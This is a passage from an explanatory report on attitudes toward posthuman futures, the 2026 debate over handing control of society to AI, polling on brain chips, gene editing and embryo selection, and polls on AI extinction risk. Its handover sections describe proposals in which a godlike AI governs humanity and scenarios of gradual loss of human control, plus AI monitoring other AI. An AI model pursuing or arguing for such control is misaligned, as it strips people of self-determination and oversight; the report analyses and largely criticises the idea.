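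Torres is right that the label covers only one way ordinary humans could disappear. A poll that asked only whether AI should replace humanity would miss everyone who hoped that enhanced people would. But the examples show an interest in transformation, not a wish for unmodified humans to die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that they should. The charge that these people support extinction rests on Torres's prediction that posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans. Someone who expects the two to live side by side may be mistaken, but that does not make them a supporter of extinction.

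Samuel shares some of Torres's worries but does not want to keep humans exactly as they are. Farming reshaped human jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping attention, so Samuel thinks humanists who find value only in fixed human traits have no way to decide which changes to accept. They would have to oppose all enhancement or explain why some changes are compatible with staying human.

### The handover debate

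In autumn 2026, the public argument shifted from whether humans should exist to whether they should stay in charge. In October, the writer Connor Williams argued on his blog that support for handing control over to AI was mainstream in effective altruism, which has close ties to AI safety research and to Anthropic. The term "handoverism" spread after the writer Ruxandra Teslo published an essay on November 11.

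Teslo began by describing a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed and that it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in the city considered this one of the better outcomes. She distinguished them from the few who welcome extinction, to whom she felt she had little to say.

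Her main objection is that people would be well looked after but would no longer direct their civilisation. She asks what democracy could mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would get to consent to it. She also complains that supporters rarely explain how a handover would work, and calls *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent AI safety researchers, the most concrete account.

Teslo was responding in part to "Against Against Handover", an essay by the widely read blogger Scott Alexander that sets out several versions of a handover. She takes him to favour the fifth, called "God", in which people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned (that its goal is what is good for them), and tell it to arrange the world "as you see fit".

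Alexander's proposal depends on that condition. If the AI were fully aligned and people valued running their own affairs, it would presumably let them continue, and a handover might change little in daily life. If people wrongly believed it was aligned, they would have no way to take the power back. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be certain enough of an AI's benevolence. Alexander's supporters can answer that humans also make catastrophic mistakes in governing themselves, and that an AI known to be wiser would make fewer. Even then, people might object to being ruled by it, as an adult might object to a kind and competent guardian who made all their decisions.

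A week later, Williams (2026) extended the argument to the AI industry in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, calling effective altruism too close to AI companies and too open to handing them humanity's future through their machines, and urging humanists to take the lead instead. By then, industry leaders were distancing themselves from the idea. Altman told a New York Times conference in November that gradually handing over society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta also warned against a handover, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

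On November 25, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to a widespread idea at Anthropic that superintelligent AI should take over "some decision-making power" from humans. Critics told Axios that this would put people on a slippery slope to losing their free will. Amodei replied the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared a handover to autocracy, which might also make decisions faster. Axios stood by its report.

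Amodei's denial does not quite contradict the Axios report. According to Axios, people at Anthropic were willing to give up some decisions, whereas Amodei denied the much stronger claim that he wants to give up free will. He also accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to do more tasks by itself in many areas, but with limits where this threatens severe job losses or where AI helps build the next generation of AI.

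His distinction is clear for one car or one drug, but it becomes less clear as the tasks add up, because people could lose power without any parliament voting for a handover. If AI systems wrote the laws, ran the banks and planned the army's supplies, elected politicians might still sign everything without understanding it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears an outcome like this, in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. Teslo adds that workers have political power partly because others need their labour, so they could lose influence over government simply by losing their jobs.

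Critics have given several reasons for doubting Amodei's disavowal.

- Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, pointed to an old Anthropic slide, made public during litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He also argued that nobody voted for the attempt to replace human workers with machines, and that people would not vote for it if asked.
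- Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, cited the same slide, which he dated to 2023, and Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which he read as picturing a world where AI does everything essential while humans enjoy the benefits.
- Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and said that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

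The Straits Times also noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

The slide is weak evidence of what Amodei believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found nothing closer to an endorsement in the public record and doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. He judged Amodei's reply consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The slide's wording is also confusing, because an AI that rules is not in a box. Writing an essay about an economy run by machines is not the same as endorsing government by machines, although critics may fairly ask how such an economy would avoid leading to such a government.

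Mowshowitz thinks the executives' sincerity matters less than their lack of an alternative. He writes that most of them know people do not want a handover, but that they talk vaguely about democracy and hope somebody, perhaps the AI itself, will work out the details. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has made one of the more specific proposals. He would use AI to monitor other AI and keep well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz says this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to do so. Mowshowitz concludes that every plan except not building superintelligence either leads to a handover or is at least as bad as one.

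An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described how a handover to AI could happen even if everyone opposed it. He argued that organisations that embrace AI have done better than those that hold back, so organisations drift toward giving it more control, whatever their original goals. If he is right, we can learn little about whether a handover will happen by asking leaders if they support one.

### What Americans think of AI utopias

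The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans, selected to represent the country's adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) published the main results in *Building an unpopular world* on November 28.

| Future | Response |
|---|---|
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| Humans make all major decisions | 68% want this |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
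| A world without work | 65% reject it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

Chance could shift these percentages by only about two points in a sample of this size, so it does not explain the majorities. A tendency to agree with whatever a pollster suggests probably does not explain them either, because people favoured humans both by supporting human decisions and by opposing rights for AI. But the eight-point gap between the two results about AI running the world shows how much the exact question can affect the answers.

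Teslo sees the results as a rejection of even a future in which AI goes well. But people who dislike a utopia may not believe in it. Someone asked about a world run by superintelligent AI may imagine a tyrant or an error-prone system, even if the question was meant to describe something benevolent. Similarly, a world without work would appeal to far fewer people if they expected to be poor in it. To learn whether people object to AI rule itself, a pollster would have to persuade them that the AI would rule well, and then check that they believed it.

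About two-thirds of respondents reject a world in which nobody works, but the Americans surveyed by Friis and Riley would let AI take over 58% of occupations if it were better and cheaper than human workers. The samples differed, but the results may mean that people accept automation only while other jobs are available.

Opposition to legal rights for AI may also depend on whether people think the AI has feelings. When Dreksler and colleagues told members of the public to assume that an AI had feelings, 49% supported giving it rights to things such as energy. Some of the 72% who opposed legal rights in the Blue Rose poll may have assumed that AI has no feelings.

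Humans survive in all the futures in the table, so the poll is evidence about attitudes toward handover and automation but not replacement. People who reject living under a superintelligent AI would probably also reject human extinction in favor of one, but the poll didn't include that question. It also doesn't show how Americans would compare these futures with one in which humans changed themselves to keep up with AI.

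The 41% who did not reject living under superintelligent AI include everyone who was unsure or had no view, as well as supporters. The 20% who would welcome a world without work are a clearer minority. Teslo notes that a similar share of Americans, 23%, told Pew they wanted the United States to take over Greenland.

### How common these views are among AI workers

Most claims about the views of AI workers come from conversations. Lanier says talk of humanity getting out of the way is common at researchers' dinners and parties, but that the few people who believe in it matter mainly because of their positions. The Wall Street Journal essay calls this a niche view. Vox says it is not fringe, citing the people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's event. But some guests may have come out of curiosity, and one keynote speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience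 that AI should be a tool.

Estimates of support for a handover are higher. Williams quotes Teslo's guess that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports one, and that the share is higher inside AI companies. Teslo has the advantage of having talked to people who would not answer a stranger's questionnaire honestly. But she had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, and people with striking opinions are easier to remember. Her guess also can't be used to estimate how many people would accept extinction, a position she thinks is uncommon.

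People who hear AI workers predict a bleak future may also mistake the prediction for approval. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable, and that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI. He was describing what he expects, which doesn't mean he welcomes it, though critics can reasonably ask why he continues the work.

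Surveys of researchers are more systematic, but they mostly measure optimism. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 57% of the experts also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, almost the same as the public's 55%.

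For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Because the survey gave extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, researchers who would welcome AI successors had no obvious way to say so. The optimists could include both people who expect AI to cure cancer and people who expect it to take humanity's place.

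Dreksler and colleagues came closer to the question in their survey by asking what people would grant to an AI that could feel. The AI researchers they surveyed were reluctant to give it autonomy or political rights, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread wish to put AI in charge. The researchers answered in May 2024, and most did not work at the few companies building the most powerful systems, where support for handing control to AI could be considerably higher.

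## How these attitudes affect support for human enhancement

Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both promoted merging with machines as a response to powerful AI. Such a merger would probably begin with modest enhancements, such as an implant that improves a healthy person's memory. Someone might refuse that implant because it requires brain surgery, or because it looks like a first step toward a posthuman future. A safer device would change the minds of people who object to the surgery, but those who fear where enhancement leads might worry more as the devices improved.

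### Treatment and enhancement

Treatment, unlike enhancement, cures or prevents a disease or restores a lost ability. An implant that lets a paralysed man move his hand is treatment, while one that lets a healthy accountant calculate twice as fast is enhancement. Some writers call mind uploading "radical enhancement", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*, so "enhancement" covers very different degrees of change.

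Treatment is hard to distinguish from enhancement. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that a vaccine prevents disease but also improves a healthy person's immune system, and that a drug to slow ageing would be just as hard to classify. For traits such as intelligence, any definition of "normal" needs an arbitrary cut-off. If the cut-off were an IQ of 70, a pill that raised intelligence would be treatment for a child who scored 69 and enhancement for one who scored 71.

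People still have reasons to distinguish treatment from enhancement. A paralysed person gains enough from an implant to justify the risk of surgery, while a healthy person gains less and has more to lose. Enhancement could also widen the gaps between people, which treatment tends to narrow. Other people object to any enhancement beyond normal human abilities. UPI (2016) quoted a woman in a focus group who would draw the line at health, productivity and a good quality of life, and who called "super strength or computer [chip] thinking" unnatural. A free and perfectly safe enhancement would remove the first two objections but not hers.

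### Brain chips, gene editing and exoskeletons

The most detailed survey on these questions is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022. Pew surveyed 10,260 US adults in 2021 about computer chips implanted in the brain, changes to the DNA of embryos, and robotic exoskeletons with built-in AI.

| | Brain chip | Gene editing | Exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement described | Process information far more quickly and accurately | Greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease | Greatly increase strength for manual work |
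| See it as no different from other ways humans better themselves | 35% | 46% | 62% |
| Expect widespread use to improve things | 24% (people's decisions) | 39% (quality of life) | 32% (working conditions) |
| Favour its use as treatment | 77% (movement for paralysed people) | 71% (treating a person's existing condition) | 79% (helping people with physical limitations) |

Brain chips were the least popular. Only 20% of Americans would want one for themselves, while 78% would not. 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it would be a bad idea, and 31% weren't sure.

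The goal of faster thinking was more popular than the chip. When Pew Research Center asked about unspecified techniques that would let some people process information far better, 47% said they would be excited. The gap suggests that many people object to the method more than to the result, although being excited about something isn't the same as wanting it for oneself.

Support for brain chips also depended heavily on who would benefit. The share in favour was 64% for treating mental decline in old age, 32% for translating thoughts into text, and 25% for searching the internet by thought. Translating thoughts into text can also be a treatment, and Pew Research Center itself describes an implant that did this for a patient with a severe spinal cord injury. But the question did not mention a patient, so respondents may have pictured a healthy person using the chip for convenience.

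Even when the purpose of gene editing was to prevent serious disease rather than to enhance, 49% of respondents said they would not want it for their own baby. Their objections may concern consent and inheritance. Of all respondents, 53% said editing would be more acceptable if doctors used it only on adults, who can consent to it, and 48% said the same if the changes did not pass to later generations.

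Brain chips would be more acceptable to 59% of respondents if people could turn the effects on and off. A person can find an idea more acceptable and still reject it, so Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, overstates this finding by taking it to mean that six in ten Americans would consider an implant with an off switch.

Pew Research Center asked similar questions in 2016, when about two-thirds of Americans did not want a brain chip. According to Popular Science's *Most Americans Are Still Wary Of Becoming Superhumans*, 69% were worried about brain chips and 68% about gene editing. The share who did not want a brain chip rose to 78% in the later survey, but this does not show that opposition grew, because the two surveys described the technologies differently.

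### Newer polls on implants and embryos

In early 2024, Neuralink announced its first implant in a human. That July, *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reported a YouGov survey in 17 countries and territories in which 20% of respondents (25% of men and 15% of women) would consider a brain chip. By September 2026, *Brain implant rivalry* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) described brain chips as entering clinical practice.

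It is unclear whether seeing patients use implants has made healthy people want them. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices for Sleep, Focus or Mood* reports on a 2026 survey of 500 Americans by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but those devices need no surgery. People interested in living longer also seem to prefer modest changes. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (2026) found that Americans were more interested in growing old gracefully, and perhaps a little more slowly, than in reversing ageing.

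More recent evidence concerns embryo selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to implant. Companies now offer to inform that choice by estimating each embryo's genetic chances of disease, and in some cases of high intelligence. Unlike gene editing, this doesn't alter any embryo. The bioethicist Rémy Furrer, quoted by Harvard Medical School, says that the practice is largely unregulated in the United States and that the risk scores can create false expectations.

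*Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly when selecting embryos* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. People usually say they are more comfortable with screening for disease. Yet when participants had to choose between particular embryos, they avoided a risk of low IQ about as strongly as a risk of heart disease. The distinction between treatment and enhancement influenced these choices much less than it influences people's general opinions. But avoiding low intelligence is close to avoiding a disability, and participants might have cared less about raising a child's intelligence from average to brilliant.

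*Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (Brown, 2025) reports a poll that seems to contradict this one. Four in five of the 1,100 Americans surveyed had at least some concern about how people could use embryo screening, and only a small minority wanted to use the new tests. The poll's sponsor, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, wants Congress to ban or regulate the tests. The two polls can both be right, because a person may worry about a technology's effect on society and still use it for their own child. Hypothetical questions also make the decision easier than it is in real life. *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence*, an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, notes that real parents would have to consider cost and risk, and whether to go through IVF at all if they could conceive without it.

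### Traits that feel like part of the self

People's willingness to accept an enhancement may depend on which trait it changes. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reported four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their mental, emotional and social traits. Participants rated how fundamental 19 traits were to personal identity. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness most fundamental. People were much more reluctant to enhance the traits they considered fundamental. For example, they might take a pill to concentrate better but refuse one that made them more at ease in company.

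Participants' most common concern was authenticity. Someone who becomes kinder by taking a pill may wonder whether the kindness is really theirs. But when participants said which enhancements the law should ban, they thought mainly about fairness and competition. Riis and colleagues likewise found that people's moral judgement of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Polls about personal use are therefore a poor guide to which enhancements people would vote to allow.

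The researchers also tested advertising slogans that presented a drug as either enhancing or enabling the fundamental self. For example, an advertisement for a drug against shyness could promise to turn users into new, more confident people or to bring out the confident people they already were. The enabling slogans made people more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait, and the preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared.

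Enabling slogans may work by making enhancement seem like treatment, because the drug appears to remove an obstacle rather than add something foreign. If so, people's reluctance to change themselves depends partly on what they think their true self is like, which advertisers can influence. However, the studies measured interest in imaginary drugs, and the effect might disappear once people talk to a doctor or a sceptical friend.

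Concern for the true self probably doesn't explain why most Americans reject brain chips. The chip in the 2021 survey would help people process information faster, which seems closer to memory and concentration than to kindness. This is only an inference, since Riis and colleagues studied drugs, not implants.

### Seeing enhanced people as less human

People also judge others who enhance themselves. In *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) found that participants dehumanised people who used a product to raise their mental abilities above normal, but not people who used it to restore lost abilities. They define dehumanising someone as denying that the person has emotional ability and likening them to a robot. The product's dangers cannot explain the difference, since both groups used the same product.

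Castelo and colleagues concluded that dehumanisation plays a key role in consumers' reluctance to use enhancement products. Enhancement seems to make people more like machines, while humanlike robots threaten human identity through the opposite change. Thinking faster does not logically imply feeling less, but people may believe it does because they assume that reason crowds out emotion or because they associate extraordinary mental powers with computers.

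Observers may also admire enhanced people. In *Served by a cyborg*, Hess, Mende and colleagues ran three studies of how customers respond to service workers with enhancement technology. They considered "superhumanisation" as well as dehumanisation. A worker with an exoskeleton might remind some customers of a machine and others of a superhero.

People tend to support social changes that they expect to make others warmer and more moral. If a single implant makes a person seem colder, a population of posthumans might seem colder still, and this could greatly reduce support for enhancement. Neither Castelo and colleagues nor Hess and colleagues asked participants about such a population in their experiments.

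### The reversal test

Some philosophers suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present situation. They cite a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had a much more reliable supply. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price, about 60% of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose what the other group had.

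The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose a safe and cheap therapy would raise everyone's IQ by five points, and Anna thinks this would make the world worse because people would become bored more easily and invent deadlier weapons. To apply the test, Anna imagines lowering everyone's IQ by five points instead, which by her reasoning would make people less bored and less dangerous. If she thinks this would also be bad, she must believe that the present level of intelligence is better than the levels just above and below it. That would be a surprising coincidence, so she needs to explain it. If she can't, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

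People sometimes have a good reason to oppose changing a human trait in either direction. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit, and making everyone shorter would be just as inconvenient, so a person can oppose both changes without being biased.

Anna could reply that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord answer that conditions have changed. Larger brains needed more food and made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in much of the world and doctors can perform caesareans. Evolution also favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits make their lives go well.

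She could also argue that the change would be too disruptive or risky. The authors answer with a second thought experiment, the double reversal test:

1. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the harm. Most people would accept the therapy.
2. Years later, the poison starts to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning.
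3. Someone proposes adding more poison to keep intelligence where it is. Almost everyone would refuse.

A person who refuses has decided that greater intelligence is worth having, even after allowing for disruption and unknown effects. The authors conclude that it would also have been worth having if nobody had been poisoned.

This argument assumes that the therapy is medically safe, but many Americans doubt that real enhancements would be. In the 2021 survey, 78% thought it likely that people would use brain chips before anyone fully understood the health effects. Someone with that worry has little reason to consider whether more intelligence would be good.

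The argument also concerns consequences, so it does not settle whether some changes are wrong in themselves. Anna could also appeal to G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to keep existing valuable things. She could then refuse to change human nature in either direction without claiming that its present state is the best possible. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, literature or humour, and following Cohen's principle might have deprived them of all three. But *Australopithecus* no longer exists, and a member of the tribe who wanted it to survive might not have thought our music made up for its disappearance.

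Inequality is a harder case. The authors imagine that only the rich could afford the therapy, and ask whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. Few people would say yes, which suggests that they care about more than equality. But the authors concede that the test works less well for a person of average welfare, because either raising or lowering that person's welfare makes society less equal.

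The reversal test is less conclusive for posthuman futures than for small improvements. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that it gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because a wide range of possible values is more likely to contain an optimum. Someone could therefore welcome five extra IQ points and reject a hundred without being inconsistent. In another footnote, however, they imagine a long series of poisonings and therapies that leaves people far more intelligent, and ask at which step anyone should have refused. Someone who accepts every small step but rejects the end result has to explain where to stop, or why the speed of the change matters.

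### Whether fear of posthuman futures lowers support

Status quo bias and other attitudes could lower support for both modest enhancement and posthuman futures. To test whether people's views of posthuman futures affect their support for enhancement, researchers would have to change those views and then measure support for, say, a memory pill. Neither the Pew surveys nor the experiments by Riis and colleagues and Castelo and colleagues did this, so any effect can only be inferred from the available evidence.

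The strong support for medical implants suggests that attitudes toward posthuman futures don't have a large effect on support for enhancement. Anyone who rejected brain chips because they lead to posthumans should also hesitate over chips for paralysed people, since the same companies can develop both. According to the Pew Research Center, Neuralink's stated mission is to help people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Yet only 8% of Americans opposed implants for paralysed people. Most people either don't think about where the technology might lead or trust society to limit its use.

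Some answers suggest a fear of changing humanity. In the 2021 survey, 70% thought it likely that brain chips would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people, and 63% said that chips were "meddling with nature" and crossed a line. The second question's only other answer was that chips are no different from other ways of bettering ourselves, so a person who thought the surgery too dangerous might have chosen "meddling with nature" as the closer answer.

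Religion probably lowers support for both brain chips and mind uploading. Among highly religious Americans, 81% saw brain chips as meddling with nature, compared with half of the least religious. A similar divide existed in 2016, when the figure for highly religious people was 65%, according to Scientific American. Religious Americans also approved less of mind uploading, though this was partly tied to their other moral views. Religion cannot be the whole explanation, because even among the least religious, 44% thought brain chips were a bad idea for society and only 20% thought they were a good one.

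Concerns about fairness could also affect opinions of both enhancement and posthuman futures, because a small group of enhanced people might dominate everyone else. In the 2021 survey, 57% of respondents expected brain chips to widen the gap between rich and poor. Concern about surgery is less likely to affect both opinions, since a person can fear an operation without having a view on whether posthumans should exist.

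Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, asked 203 people in one study and 197 in another whether they would use various enhancement methods. Participants were much more willing to use "active" methods that take effort, such as memory training, than "passive" ones such as drugs, electrical stimulation, implants and gene editing. In both studies, people with more interest in science fiction accepted enhancement more readily, but the effects were small. Such people also accept mind uploading more readily, and familiarity with these ideas may make both seem less strange.

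Concern for purity fits the pattern less well. It predicts condemnation of mind uploading, but *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues, 2023) found that, after accounting for other traits, people who valued purity were less accepting only of active enhancement methods, a category that includes memory training. This is surprising, because a brain implant seems at least as likely as training to offend someone's sense of purity. The study had 257 participants and the result may be a fluke, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever makes people condemn uploading also makes them reject milder enhancements.

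Concerns about safety and fairness, along with religious beliefs, can therefore explain much of the opposition to modest enhancement without any fear of a posthuman future. That fear may still add to the opposition, especially among people who object to altering nature. Attitudes toward enhancement could also influence attitudes toward a posthuman future, because people who already find implants repellent have a reason to dislike a future in which everyone has one.

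### Enhancement to keep up with AI

Fear of being surpassed by AI could make enhancement more attractive. If machines become better at most jobs, a worker might accept a brain chip they would otherwise refuse. Grinschgl and colleagues mention rapid progress in AI and the fear of losing jobs as reasons people now discuss the need for cognitive enhancement so much. But they did not test whether thinking about AI makes people more willing to enhance themselves, and neither did the surveys of brain chips.

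Competition between people is the closest comparison. *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* describes an online experiment that asked 2,877 students at German universities how willing they would be to take imaginary drugs, varying the drugs' features and the social setting. Students were more willing when use was common among their peers and less willing when the people around them strongly disapproved or side effects were likely. However, 65.3% firmly refused to take any. In the 2021 survey, 60% of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread, and 73% thought most parents would feel pressure to have their babies' genes edited.

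Competition with AI may give people less reason to enhance themselves than competition with other people does. People find it less humiliating to lose their job to a robot than to another worker, so pride may motivate them less. A student can keep up with classmates by taking the same drug they take, but keeping up with AI would require enhancements that work well, and Grinschgl and colleagues note that most current methods do little or nothing for healthy adults. An embryo selected for intelligence in 2026 would not start work until the 2040s, after AI has had many years to improve. People who fear AI might therefore prefer to slow it down, and those who only want its abilities can use it on a phone without surgery.

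Polls show no sign of a surge in demand for brain chips since ChatGPT's release in 2022. In 2021, 20% of Americans wanted one, and in 2024, 20% of people in YouGov's international survey would consider one. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't rule out a modest increase. Neither asked respondents to imagine losing their work to AI.

People who enhanced themselves to compete with AI might be worse off socially. If observers see people with extraordinary mental abilities as robotic, a lawyer with a brain chip could keep her job but seem less human to her clients. This would hurt her most in work where clients want human warmth, which is also the work they are least willing to hand over to machines.

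## How these attitudes affect support for AI development

To avoid being surpassed by machines, Americans seem to prefer holding AI back over trying to keep up with it. About two-thirds think AI is developing too fast, while about a fifth want a brain chip.

Many of the latest polls date from September 2026, when extinction was in the news and people who build AI were publicly warning about the technology. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei then called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

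### Likelihood, worry and policy

Politico's poll came closest to measuring how likely people think extinction is. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online on September 13–15. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, while 22% saw a very small risk or none.

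These answers don't specify probabilities. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity could call that a moderate risk, because the stakes are so high, or a very small one. The 27% of voters who told another pollster in early summer that AI was likely to cause extinction probably correspond more closely to the 37% who chose one of the top two answers here. The 17% who were almost certain may include some careless respondents.

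Survey questions about AI alone also leave out competing dangers. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults in August to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll on what people thought of the pace of AI development. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on September 24–28.

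| What the question measured | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Worry | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
| View of the pace | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Policy | Pausing development to reduce risks, or continuing for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
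| Policy | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The first and fourth rows come from the same Politico poll. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of extinction and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk without choosing a pause. The true share is higher if some people who wanted a pause saw little risk of extinction.

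Supporters of the two main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election differed slightly more on policy than on the danger. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it. Harris voters were 14 points more likely to support a pause (58% to 44%) and 12 points less likely to support continuing (28% to 40%). Trump has opposed slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, which gives his voters a reason to accept a danger that most of them recognise. The margins of error are larger for these groups than for the whole sample, so the poll cannot establish that politics affects views on policy more than beliefs about the danger.

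### The trend since 2023

General unease about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then stopped rising. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, or the reverse. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in summer 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Only 9% were more excited than concerned in the latest survey, down from 15% in December 2022.

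Worry about extinction has followed a different course, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares its 2023 figures with new ones from September 2026:

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

In 2023, conservatives were if anything slightly more worried than liberals. Since then, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals and stayed the same among conservatives. It is unclear from these two readings, taken three years apart, when the rise happened. Some of the gap already existed in March 2026, when YouGov asked about technology in general and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that it would end the human race. The September warnings may have widened the gap.

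It is harder to say why only liberals changed. The warnings reached everyone, but conservatives also heard a president they support dismiss them. Liberals may have become more suspicious of the industry as the Trump administration championed it. They might also express concern about AI partly to show disapproval of the president, since 67% of all adults told AP-NORC they disapproved of how he was handling the issue.

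YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the same division. In its September 18–21 poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Views of the pace of AI may be dividing along party lines too. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Republicans may have moved toward Trump's position over the summer while Democrats hardly changed, but the two organisations recruit people differently and worded the question differently, so their results may not be comparable.

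Public opinion as a whole changed less in September than the headlines suggest. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already thought the pace was too fast in February, almost the same share as AP-NORC found after the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings may have given people who already disliked the pace of AI a new reason to dislike it.

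Young adults may be an exception. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among the young. In YouGov's June poll, adults under 45 were still more likely than older people to think the pace of AI development was about right (28% against 18%). But in September, AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60.

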